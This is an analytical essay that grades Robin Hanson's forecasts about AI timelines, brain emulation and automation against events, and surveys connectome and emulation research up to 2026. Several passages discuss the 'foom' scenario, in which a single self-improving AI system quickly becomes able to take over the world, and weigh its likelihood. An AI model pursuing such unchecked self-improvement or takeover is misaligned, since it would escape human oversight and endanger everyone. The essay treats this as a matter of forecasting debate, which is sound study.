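# How Robin Hanson's forecasts about AI have turned out

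## Which forecasts about AI has Robin Hanson put on record?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has published forecasts about artificial intelligence for most of two decades. He generally predicts slow progress. He expects AI to take a century or more to match people in all areas, and thinks computer copies of human brains will probably do so first. He also expects machines to take over jobs at roughly the pace they always have.

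Hanson did AI research between 1985 and 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he recalls giving a talk on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, where someone in the audience asked how it could be AI, since it used math. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he also holds master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated brains. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, in which people trade on future events. That may explain why he is more willing than most academics to put a number or date on an opinion, or to bet on it.

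In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, about how suddenly AI might arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a live debate they held in 2011. Several of Hanson's forecasts come from one short post in the 2008 exchange, "Setting the Stage" (18 November 2008), which lists where he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed.

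### The terms

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, copied from a scan in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Hanson calls this an "em", though his 2008 post on the subject used the word "bot". De novo AI is built from general algorithms and training rather than copied from a brain. The 2008 debaters mostly called it "hand-coded" AI. That term sounds odd now that the leading systems learn most of what they do from data, but the contrast with emulation is the same.

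Human-level AI, unless a source defines it differently, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. A program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify, nor does one that could do an accountant's job but would cost ten times the accountant's salary.

Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar past cases went and setting aside the details that make the present case feel special. For example, to estimate how long a new kitchen will take, it is usually better to ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took than to study the builder's plan. Yudkowsky accepted this for problems that have similar causes, but argued that when something is unprecedented, people will only end up disagreeing over which past cases count as similar. Hanson replied that every event is new in its details, and that economists who study growth and innovation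 already have well-tested ways of deciding which features to compare.

Hanson's own use of the method sometimes yields dramatic predictions. He counted perhaps four occasions in the very long run when growth jumped to a much faster rate: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their spacing he inferred that another jump was perhaps already overdue, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. A later post, quoted in the critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, gives a gentler forecast of a transition sometime in the next few centuries. It would last about a decade and cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to a few months or less. Hanson takes the prospect of enormous change seriously, but he doubts that it is close or that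 one machine will bring it about.

Hanson most doubts the scenario called foom, a very fast, local jump in which one AI system improves itself until it far outstrips everyone else. As he paraphrases the idea, a single computer might go within days from below human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world.

### The forecasts

The first forecast is that brain emulations will arrive before directly coded AI. In 2008 Hanson projected that emulation would take two to six decades, which puts it between 2028 and 2068. He guessed that it would come first because veteran AI researchers thought success by direct coding was many decades off.

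Four years later he gave what is probably his best-known estimate, that human-level AI would take at least a century at current rates of progress. He based it on an informal poll of experts about their own fields, and he stood by it in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. In "Setting the Stage", he had agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. The two statements are consistent if emulation counts as machine intelligence and comes first. His forecast of machine intelligence this century therefore depends mostly on emulation.

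In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), Hanson argued that the new machine-learning methods suited only a few very large prediction problems, and that most firms needed simpler statistics on cleaner data. According to *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models …* (2020), a question the forecasting site Metaculus opened in August 2020, he also bet that OpenAI's GPT series of large language models would bring in less than $1 billion in revenue from customers before 2025. Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

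Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* quotes one of Hanson's many posts on automation, "This Time Isn't Different", in which he observed that each boom brings loud predictions of mass unemployment while machines go on displacing workers at a "pretty slow & steady rate". He seems to have kept this view. In 2025, a reader commenting on an Overcoming Bias post about the slow spread of general-purpose technologies invited him to bet on unemployment or on AI's economic impact at the end of the decade. The reply, unsigned but evidently Hanson's, was that he would bet on both staying near their usual ranges.

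Hanson has also forecast that AI progress will be gradual and spread over many tools, with no single system suddenly getting far ahead of the others.

| Forecast | Date and source | Wording | What would show it right | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations before de novo AI | 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky | "I guess emulation will come first" | A working emulation of a person exists before any de novo AI reaches human level | De novo AI reaches human level first |
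| At least a century to human-level AI, at current rates | 2012, Hanson; repeated 2019, AI Impacts | "we probably have at least a century to go" | No human-level AI before about 2112 | Human-level AI decades before 2112 |
| The AI boom will bust | 2016, Hanson | "this boom must soon bust" | Interest and investment collapse within a few years, with few large uses to show for them | The boom keeps growing, with large new revenues in many industries |
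| GPT models earn little | 2020, Metaculus | Metaculus' wording: "< $1Bn in customer revenue before 2025" | Customers pay less than $1 billion for GPT models before 2025 | Customers pay $1 billion or more |
| Slow, steady automation | 2016, Hanson | "isn't the sort of thing that can remake the world economy in two decades" | Job losses to machines stay within the historical range until about 2036 | Machines displace something like half of all jobs in that time |
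| Gradual progress over many tools | 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky | "a single suddenly superpowerful AI is pretty unlikely" | Abilities grow by many modest steps, and rivals stay close behind the leader | One new design multiplies performance at most tasks, or one system leaves all others behind |

The table's test for automation comes from Hanson himself. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson answered that even if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, that rate of job loss would be historically ordinary. He said it would be clearly outside the historical range only if another ten jobs as big as driving disappeared in the same period.

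### Why he expects progress to be gradual

Hanson's other forecasts depend on his forecast of gradual progress more than is obvious at first. In 2008 he imagined a firm, UberTool, which plans to improve its tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep everything secret until it can dominate most industries. He considered what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right vision, a skilled team and a long head start, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a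 large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart was absurd because Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people developing them, whereas a self-improving AI would work on its own mind. This is a serious objection, and one failed case from the 1960s isn't enough to refute it.

Hanson based his later arguments on a claim about intelligence itself. In *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes of a meeting with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, he described the brain as a collection of many different modules, several of which may take part in a single task. He argued that the more modules there are, the less a breakthrough in any one of them can improve overall performance. He compared modules to industries, saying that Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own business but a small one relative to the world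 economy. By 2019 he was making the point in terms of lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He told AI Impacts that the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly over time, and that citations in every academic field, including mathematics, are spread over many papers more than they are concentrated in a few.

He also said he would change his mind if a better architecture could improve performance by a factor of 10 or 100, because somebody could find one and suddenly be far ahead. A 10% improvement would be worth having but would change little about the timing. Researchers could test this by separately varying the basic architecture of AI systems and the effort put into them, and measuring how much each contributes.

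There are two claims here, and one could be wrong while the other is right. The first is that no single system will get far ahead of the rest, and the second is that ability comes from many separate, specialised tools. If one general method worked for most kinds of mental task, and a dozen companies all had it within a year of each other, that would count against the second claim but not the first.

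The first claim is also hard to score. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Both should mostly have expected years without such a takeover. If it never happens, someone who put the chance at 1% will have given the actual outcome a 99% chance, and someone who said 10% will have given it 90%, so the evidence would favour the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

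### Grading a forecast before its date

A forecast is settled when the event has happened or the deadline has passed, and the wording is clear enough to leave little room for dispute. The revenue bet is a model example because it specifies a sum and a date. A forecast leans one way when it has no final answer yet, or is worded too loosely to have one, but events so far have been much more likely under one answer than the other. A forecast is not yet due when its date is still ahead and the evidence so far would look about the same either way.

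Some of the wording is loose. "Soon" has no date, and Hanson predicted a bust only to the extent that the boom rested on hopes of remaking the economy, so a boom built on more modest hopes could continue without contradicting him. The century estimate assumes current rates of progress, so on a strict reading an acceleration could never prove it wrong. But that reading would make the estimate useless as a guide to the future, and Hanson did not treat it that way. In 2019 he granted to AI Impacts that past experience would stop being relevant if the regime changed, but said that we were still in a similar one, a claim that events can contradict.

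Hanson holds that AI progress is smooth, which commits him to a schedule as well as a date, so people alive today can check his forecast about the next century against milestones. If progress is smooth, the arrival date should fall within something like 10% of the estimate. A steady pace that leaves at least a century to go covers at most 1% of the remaining distance each year, or at most 14% between October 2012 and October 2026. With two centuries to go, it covers 7% over the same period. If progress instead came in one huge lump, the forecast would be almost impossible to check today. Hanson worked through that case himself and found that, with an average wait of two centuries and a single jump at the end, the chance of arrival is about 1 in 200 each year, and the quiet years beforehand reveal very little.

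A missed milestone can count against the forecast long before 2112. How much it should change a reader's confidence depends on how surprising it is under each view. For illustration, suppose a reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 that human-level AI is a century or more away. AI then progresses so far that the result was five times as likely if human-level AI is only decades away. The odds become 4 to 5, and the reader's confidence in the longer wait falls from 80% to about 44%.

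It is hard to judge how broad an AI success is. Hanson warned AI Impacts that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, and that every boom since has produced astonishing demonstrations. So he reasonably gives little weight to one brilliant result in one field. Many such results across unrelated fields would be harder to dismiss, as would a change in the labour market. He suggested watching a survey that rates how automated each of about 800 American occupations is, on a scale of one to five. In twenty years of those ratings, he had found little change in which jobs get automated, and almost no effect on wages or employment when they do. He thought a departure from either pattern might be an early sign that AI's effects were changing.

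## Why did he expect brain emulations before AI built from scratch?

Hanson has made the case for emulations since at least March 1994, soon after he left AI research. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for the magazine *Extropy*, he asked what would happen if designing intelligence from scratch turned out to be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers would then probably match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think as well as a person. In the meantime, people might learn enough about brain cells to copy a whole brain without knowing how it thinks, creating what he called an upload.

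He cared about the order of arrival because an upload could do a person's job and could also be copied. His example was a contract lawyer who doesn't mind being copied and agrees to a new copy whenever it could earn enough for a life worth living. She would keep being copied until contract lawyers' wages fell to about the lowest she would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her. Hanson expected wages to fall in other trades too, while total wealth rose. Uploads would be much less profitable if AI built from scratch already did the work cheaply.

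### How sure he was

In 1994 Hanson thought it "rather likely" that brain emulations would come before AI built from scratch, but he gave no date or probability. He admitted in a footnote that his view of AI's difficulty was an impression from nine years of research, and that many AI researchers disagreed.

His post "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November 2008), in Hanson and Yudkowsky, describes how companies might develop and sell emulations, again without a date or odds. He chose this scenario because he understood it best, and he told commenters that it assumed emulation without any other kind of machine intelligence. *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, a later summary for people rereading the debate, calls it the scenario he thought most likely, which is more than he claimed in the post. His estimate of two to six decades comes from "Setting the Stage", posted four days earlier.

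*The Age of Em* is also more a worked-out scenario than a forecast. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show podcast that he wanted to show how much one could say about a concrete scenario by working through it carefully. In an interview with Hanson titled *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Andy Fitch noted that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. We can infer very little from that number about the chance that emulations come first, because a forecast can be wrong about many other things and still get the order of arrival right.

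The nearest thing to a probability from Hanson is an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox that emulations would dominate before any other kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who takes even odds normally thinks he has at least a 50% chance of winning, but Hanson might have settled for slightly less because he thought the main benefit of getting more people to bet on such things was to discover market odds. He seems to have kept this view for a long time. As of 2024, he still expected emulations to come before other forms of cheap AGI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online explainer.

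### Copying a brain without understanding it

Emulating a particular brain requires a scan that records every small unit, such as a cell or a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), along with its internal state and connections. It also requires models that predict how each kind of unit changes when signals reach it, and a computer that can run all those models together. Hanson argued that if the models are good enough, the emulation will respond to what it sees and hears much as the original brain would, even if it doesn't reproduce every detail.

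He compared emulating a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the old machine's instructions can translate a payroll program line by line without knowing anything about tax, but writing a new payroll program requires knowing the tax rules. Building AI from scratch is like writing the new program, except that nobody knows the equivalent rules for intelligence.

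Hanson thought that good enough models of the units exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because a brain's state is stable against small disturbances. A cup of coffee, for example, changes the brain's chemistry, but the drinker keeps the same memories and can still do the same job. Hanson accepted that the models might be hard to find, but in 1994 he reasonably thought it extremely unlikely that the brain depends on exotic effects of quantum gravity, as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested.

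None of the three requirements involves a theory of intelligence, so a forecaster can follow each one separately. Computing power is the easiest to follow. To work out how uploads might live, Hanson assumed that a brain running at normal speed would need 10^15 instructions per second. Suppose an affordable computer runs 10^12. Computers would then need to become 1,000 times faster, which takes about ten doublings, or twenty years if their power doubles every two years. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computing power than Hanson assumed, the wait would be only twenty years longer, as long as the trend continues.

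People can track scanning as a separate trend by measuring how much brain tissue a laboratory maps for a given amount of money. The cell models are much harder to forecast. Researchers can count the types of cell they have modelled, but they can't be sure the models include everything important until they combine many of them and see whether the result behaves like a brain. Until then, they don't know how many important details might be missing. Hanson gave the example of hormones, writing that a copy that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

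Emulation can't arrive until all three of its parts are ready, so a forecast based on computing power gives the earliest possible date. Hanson was right that emulation is easier to break into measurable parts than AI built from scratch. But one of those parts depends on an unknown number of discoveries, which is the same difficulty he saw in building AI from scratch.

### Waiting for insights

In *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"*, a grant proposal to the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Hanson (2015) named three possible routes to human-level AI: emulation, the steady accumulation of better software, and a breakthrough in the design of minds. Emulation would come first only if both of the other routes took longer.

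Hanson argued that steady accumulation was too slow. In his talk *The Age of Em*, which has the same title as his book, he estimated that it would take two to four centuries, based on his informal poll of experts. He thought the main obstacle was software rather than hardware. In 1994 he wrote that existing computers might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer that had little to do with the physical world.

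Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of intelligence comes down to a few deep ideas. Replying to one of Yudkowsky's posts, Hanson wrote that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that mastering them means mastering the details (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He said anyone who hopes for powerful insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need, and he didn't find the record encouraging. In "Wrapping Up" (7 December 2008), he considered whether a project might race ahead by finding one insight after another. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective (2^20), but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. In the AI research he had looked at, he had seen only endless variations on a few recycled designs.

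Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. He was right to separate them, and his point also matters for whether emulations or AI built from scratch would come first. If nobody knows how many insights AI needs, the number could be large or small.

Even if the median forecast for AI is much later than the one for emulation, it isn't safe to assume that emulation will come first, because that depends on the chance that AI arrives early. Suppose emulation will take exactly forty years, while AI has a one in three chance of needing only a few more insights and arriving in thirty years, and a two in three chance of taking centuries. The median forecast for AI is then centuries away, but there is still a one in three chance that it arrives before emulation.

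AI also wouldn't need a huge acceleration to come first. If AI built from scratch is two centuries away at the current pace and emulation is sixty years away, AI comes first if its progress averages a little over three times the current pace. If emulation is only twenty years away, AI progress has to average ten times the current pace. In 1994 or 2008, it was reasonable to give emulation a good chance of coming first, since AI research had repeatedly disappointed people and nobody had a convincing plan for reaching human level. Confidence that emulation would come first was much harder to justify, because it depended on a very long estimate for AI that many people in the field did not share.

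### Why copying might beat redesign

In his post about the bet with Fox, Hanson gave a different reason for expecting emulations to win. He argued that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have built up many detailed adaptations to their surroundings and to other complex systems. The more such detail a system contains, the less sense it makes to start from scratch rather than adapt the old system or transfer its detail to a new one.

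A better design isn't much use if everything around it suits the old one. Esperanto is an example, though not one that Hanson used. It is a designed language with a much more regular grammar than English, and it is easier to learn. But an ambitious student in Brazil or Vietnam will normally learn English, because the textbooks and contracts are in English and potential employers use it.

Hanson thought the human mind was one of the most intricately adapted systems known, and that the world economy had adapted to many of its details. Offices, training courses and job descriptions are designed for workers who learn, get bored and take instructions roughly as people do, so an emulation would fit into them from its first day. Developers of an AI built from scratch would have to reinvent whatever human abilities a job required, or employers would have to rebuild the job around the AI.

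This argument is good but incomplete, because some of the detail in a brain is of little use to an employer. A contract lawyer's brain also controls her balance and breathing, but a machine that drafts contracts needs neither. How much of the brain's detail matters for a particular job is an empirical question, and Hanson's post gives no way to estimate it.

The argument also has a bigger gap. Hanson advised reusing old systems or transferring their detail to new ones, but scanning a brain is only one way to transfer detail. People also leave much of what they know in books, letters, computer programs and recordings, and a machine that learned from those would inherit human detail without a brain scan. In the 2008 debate, Hanson had complained that researchers put too much effort into new architectures for AI systems that were "starved for content". If AI lacked content, a ready supply of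 it would help AI built from scratch. The accumulated-detail argument is therefore a good reason to expect successful machine minds to inherit a lot from people, but a weaker reason to expect them to be emulations. This gap was already present in 2008, though nobody could have known then how far learning from text would go.

### Would brain research produce AI first?

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* objects that research on emulation could lead to another kind of AI first. Scientists would have to model the brain's components, and what they learned would probably make it easier to design AI that works on the brain's principles than to finish an exact copy of a particular brain.

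But Hanson expected people to understand the brain's small units while remaining ignorant of its larger organisation. In the porting analogy, a programmer can know what each instruction does on an old computer without knowing how to design a payroll system. Similarly, scientists might know how a nerve cell fires without knowing how to design a mind.

That reply works if intelligence depends mainly on the brain's large-scale arrangement. But an emulation that couldn't learn would be a poor employee, so the cell models have to include how connections change with experience, which is close to a learning rule. If a fairly simple learning rule, applied to enough data, can produce much of the organisation by itself, then knowledge of the small units could be what AI designers need. This possibility wasn't far-fetched in 1994, when artificial neural networks, which borrow loosely from brain cells,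 already existed. Hanson needed evidence that low-level knowledge would help designers little, and it is not clear that he had any.

The usual comparison is with aircraft. Engineers learned to fly without building a mechanical bird, so perhaps they can learn to build minds without copying a brain. But people also rode horses for thousands of years before anyone could build a car, because they could use a horse without knowing how its muscles worked. If emulation is like harnessing a horse, it could come long before engineers understand the brains they are using. Emulation is much harder than making a harness, though, because it requires people to reproduce the whole brain in software.

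In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky used the bird to attack a more specific claim. Hanson expected developers to make their first working emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient by trying many shortcuts and checking that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky said that doing this without understanding how the emulation worked was a much stronger claim than emulating a whole bird. He argued that developers who understood it well enough might be able to write their own AI from scratch. He also thought that any technology that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient could upgrade their minds.

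Hanson replied that the savings were relative to a first emulation, which would probably contain far more detail than it needed. This is a fair answer for the early savings. If a team models every molecule in a synapse and finds that a single number does almost as well, it can save a lot without learning anything about thought. The answer is weaker for later savings, when the unnecessary detail is gone and the only way to save more is to change how the mind itself works.

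The cost matters a lot because an emulation has to compete with other machines as well as with people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a later assessment, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to be competitive with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If that is right, AI might soon replace emulations even if they arrived first.

### Who would pay for it?

A partial brain emulation has very little commercial value. A program that only plays chess or sorts post can make money, but a brain model that is nearly right may be insane. Hanson acknowledged in "Emulations Go Foom" that even a working emulation has little direct value if it costs more to run than any human wage. AI built from scratch can therefore pay for some of its own development, while emulation has to rely on grants and very patient investors. Hanson's comparison of the two technical problems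 leaves out this advantage.

He expected the prospect of profit to attract investors to the final stage. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, he wrote in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He expected that while a project with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, nobody able to raise the money would believe in it. Once the price fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate ten years of losses, and the others would learn from their failures.

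The arithmetic is plausible. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion prize is worth $100 billion on average. Investors who kept only 2% of the gain could expect $2 billion, twice the cost of a billion-dollar project.

In a guest post for the debate, James Miller thought that companies and rich individuals might accept a large loss to create the first emulation, because it would secure them a place in the history books. They could also rent computers instead of buying them. He roughly estimated that $300 million would pay for a thousand hours on hardware worth $3 billion, which might be enough to show that an emulation worked. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, but everyone would know that cheaper computers were coming.

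Both men were describing the last few years before success. Someone would have to develop the scanners and most of the cell models before then, and the prospect of a place in the history books doesn't attract much money when success is forty years away. Medical funders might pay for some of the work, because doctors also want to know how brain cells behave, but they have no reason to pay for scanning a whole human brain in enough detail to run it. Hanson's account explains why there would be a race once emulation was close, but not why emulation would get close before AI did.

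### How long would emulations stay ahead?

Carl Shulman, another guest contributor, accepted for the sake of argument that emulations would come first, and asked when hand-coded AI would arrive. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined emulated researchers running fast enough to fit a hundred years of study into eight hours, then splitting into a million copies. They would also have working emulations to experiment on, and he thought they could probably build a superhuman AI within a month.

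Shulman also wrote down a simple model of how emulations would speed up research on themselves. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware a project has, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

where e itself rises with s, because research makes emulations cheaper to run. For example, a thousand units of hardware that each run ten researchers at normal human speed produce 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. If that work doubles e, the same hardware produces 20,000 the next year. Progress accelerates if each round of research finds large enough savings, and slows down if the easy savings run out first.

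Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. He said a company that sells emulations for more than they cost gets rich, but rivals with money can pay for research too. Shulman replied that the first company with cost-effective emulations could get far more research for its money, because it could run copies of its own engineers while its rivals had to hire people. Shulman's argument is stronger if the company keeps its emulations to itself, since rivals could otherwise rent the same engineers. Hanson thought the company would find the revenue from selling them too tempting to give up.

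Hanson said his experience led him to expect the remaining problems in building AI from scratch to be very hard, though he granted that such a wealthy society might well solve them. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated emulations and AIs alike as little black boxes, much like people but cheaper, and never considered what would happen when someone opened a box and redesigned the mind inside.

If Shulman was right, emulations could come first, as Hanson predicted, but lead by only a few months. *If Uploads Come First* allows for such a short lead. Hanson wrote there that the upload era would probably end once human-level AI became competitive on cost or people could substantially redesign the brain. He added that the era might still seem very long to the uploads, because they could live through it at many times human speed.

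## How far has brain emulation come, compared with AI?

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on how people might one day emulate a human brain, and Hanson took part. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. In November 2008 Hanson projected that emulation would take two to six decades.

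Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could already attempt to emulate an invertebrate. They concluded that if an emulation only needs to model the electrical behaviour of brain cells, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On that schedule, a mouse emulation would be possible in the 2030s.

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The table compares their findings with the roadmap's main milestones.

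| Milestone in the 2008 roadmap | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Settle how much biological detail an emulation needs | Still open |
| Simulate an animal's body | Detailed virtual bodies exist for the worm and the fly |
| Simulate a whole organism, with its brain, body and surroundings | Partly met: a worm model with fewer than half the neurons moves towards an attractive chemical |
| Work out from a scan how each cell behaves | Not met |
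| List every part of a nervous system along with its electrical properties | Not met, even for the worm |
| Turn tissue into a working model with little human labour | Not met: people still correct the maps |
| Emulate part of a nervous system from scans | Partly met: models of the fly's visual system reproduce some of what it does |
| Emulate a worm | Not met |
| Emulate an insect or snail that can learn | Not met |
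| Emulate a mouse, then a larger mammal, then a person | Not met |

Emulation needs scans, models of cells and enough computing power. Progress on the three has been very uneven.

### Mapping the wiring

A laboratory makes a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring, by chemically preserving the dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing them under an electron microscope. Software or people then trace each neuron from slice to slice.

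The first one covered the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. A team published it in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The team pieced it together from five worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, or about $5 million. When the roadmap came out, this 22-year-old map was still the only complete one.

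In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. AI did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it. The corrections took about 19 minutes per neuron, whereas in 2018 another team had needed an average of 11.2 hours to trace each of 120 fly neurons. This is the clearest success in the field since 2008, and much of it is due to AI.

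In 2025, nine years after it was set up, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The cube contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, roughly ten times as many. The map is much less finished than the fly map. Software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

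The largest human brain sample mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have identified about 16,000 neurons in it and fully proofread 104 of them.

A project led by the Allen Institute in Seattle aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two microscopes with 91 electron beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in five years would take more than 100,000 microscopes.

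Laboratories are also trying to avoid electron microscopes by using expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can make out the synapses. One team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 300 years to image a mouse brain, and fifty would need just under seven. That seems affordable for a mouse, although somebody would still have to trace the neurons and correct the errors.

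A map of a human brain is much further from affordable. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, and at that price 100 billion human neurons would cost $10 trillion to map. A Harvard-led project had $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, and at that rate a human brain would cost about $4 trillion.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to attempt an emulation once the price fell below a billion dollars. Mapping a human brain for that much would require cutting the cost to one cent per neuron, a 10,000-fold reduction. In the four decades since the worm was mapped, the cost has fallen 165-fold. If it keeps falling at that average rate, it will reach one cent in the 2090s. Better software could bring that date forward a lot, but mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's, so each is harder to trace.

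### Why a wiring map isn't enough

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it contains little information about how a neuron responds to a signal. That response depends on the neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through, and on the receptors at its synapses. Electron microscope images reveal very little about either.

The worm is the best evidence that this matters. Researchers have known its wiring for forty years and any laptop can run 300 simple model neurons, yet nobody has built a model that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulated basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a more advanced model from 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a virtual body that senses its surroundings, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical. Its developers checked five of the neuron models against electrical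 recordings from real cells. They inferred the properties of the others from neurons with similar functions, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Much of BAAIWorm's realism therefore comes from fitting the model to data that a scan alone couldn't have supplied.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested the wiring map by using light to activate individual neurons in living worms and watching how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and no simulation of the worm includes them. Hanson had worried in 1994 about copies that got the hormones wrong, and simulating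 even a worm seems to pose a similar problem.

Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, with a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value across the whole brain. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, including which neurons a fly needs for feeding and for cleaning its antennae. This is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain a good deal about some circuits.

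These results are much weaker evidence about the rest of the brain. Shiu's team tested the model mainly on two circuits that biologists already understood well, and had used one of them to set the model's adjustable number. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, which isn't true of a living fly, and the model leaves out gap junctions and most chemical signalling. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so its favourable account of his model isn't independent.

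Researchers have modeled regions of the mouse brain but not the whole brain. Scientists at the Allen Institute simulated a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and compared its responses to moving stripes with recordings from real mice. They had to infer the connections between neurons from statistics. A later study found that the electrical currents in the model didn't match those in the animals, and researchers had to change the connections to improve the fit.

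Recording more activity from living brains would help, but researchers have never recorded single-cell activity from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The most they have managed in the worm is about half. In mice they can follow around a million neurons, slightly over 1% of the brain, and scattered light stops them seeing individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a mouse will require predicting what its cells do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody can do this reliably yet.

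### The virtual fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim drew millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body in a physics simulator.

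Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from 10 March, made more modest claims. It described the fly as a work in progress and a first step, and acknowledged that Eon had built on other scientists' connectome and brain models. Eon showed an existing kind of brain model steering an existing kind of virtual body. Combining them is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of how cells behave.

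Many neuroscientists objected to the word "upload". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article in the newsletter Preserving Hope, lists some of their questions. They asked where the data were, and how the brain model could control a body when it seemed to have no spinal cord. A fly's equivalent is its ventral nerve cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in males. If a model leaves the cord out, its developers need another way to turn the brain's signals into leg movements. A viewer then can't tell how much of the walking comes from the fly's brain and how much from the substitute.

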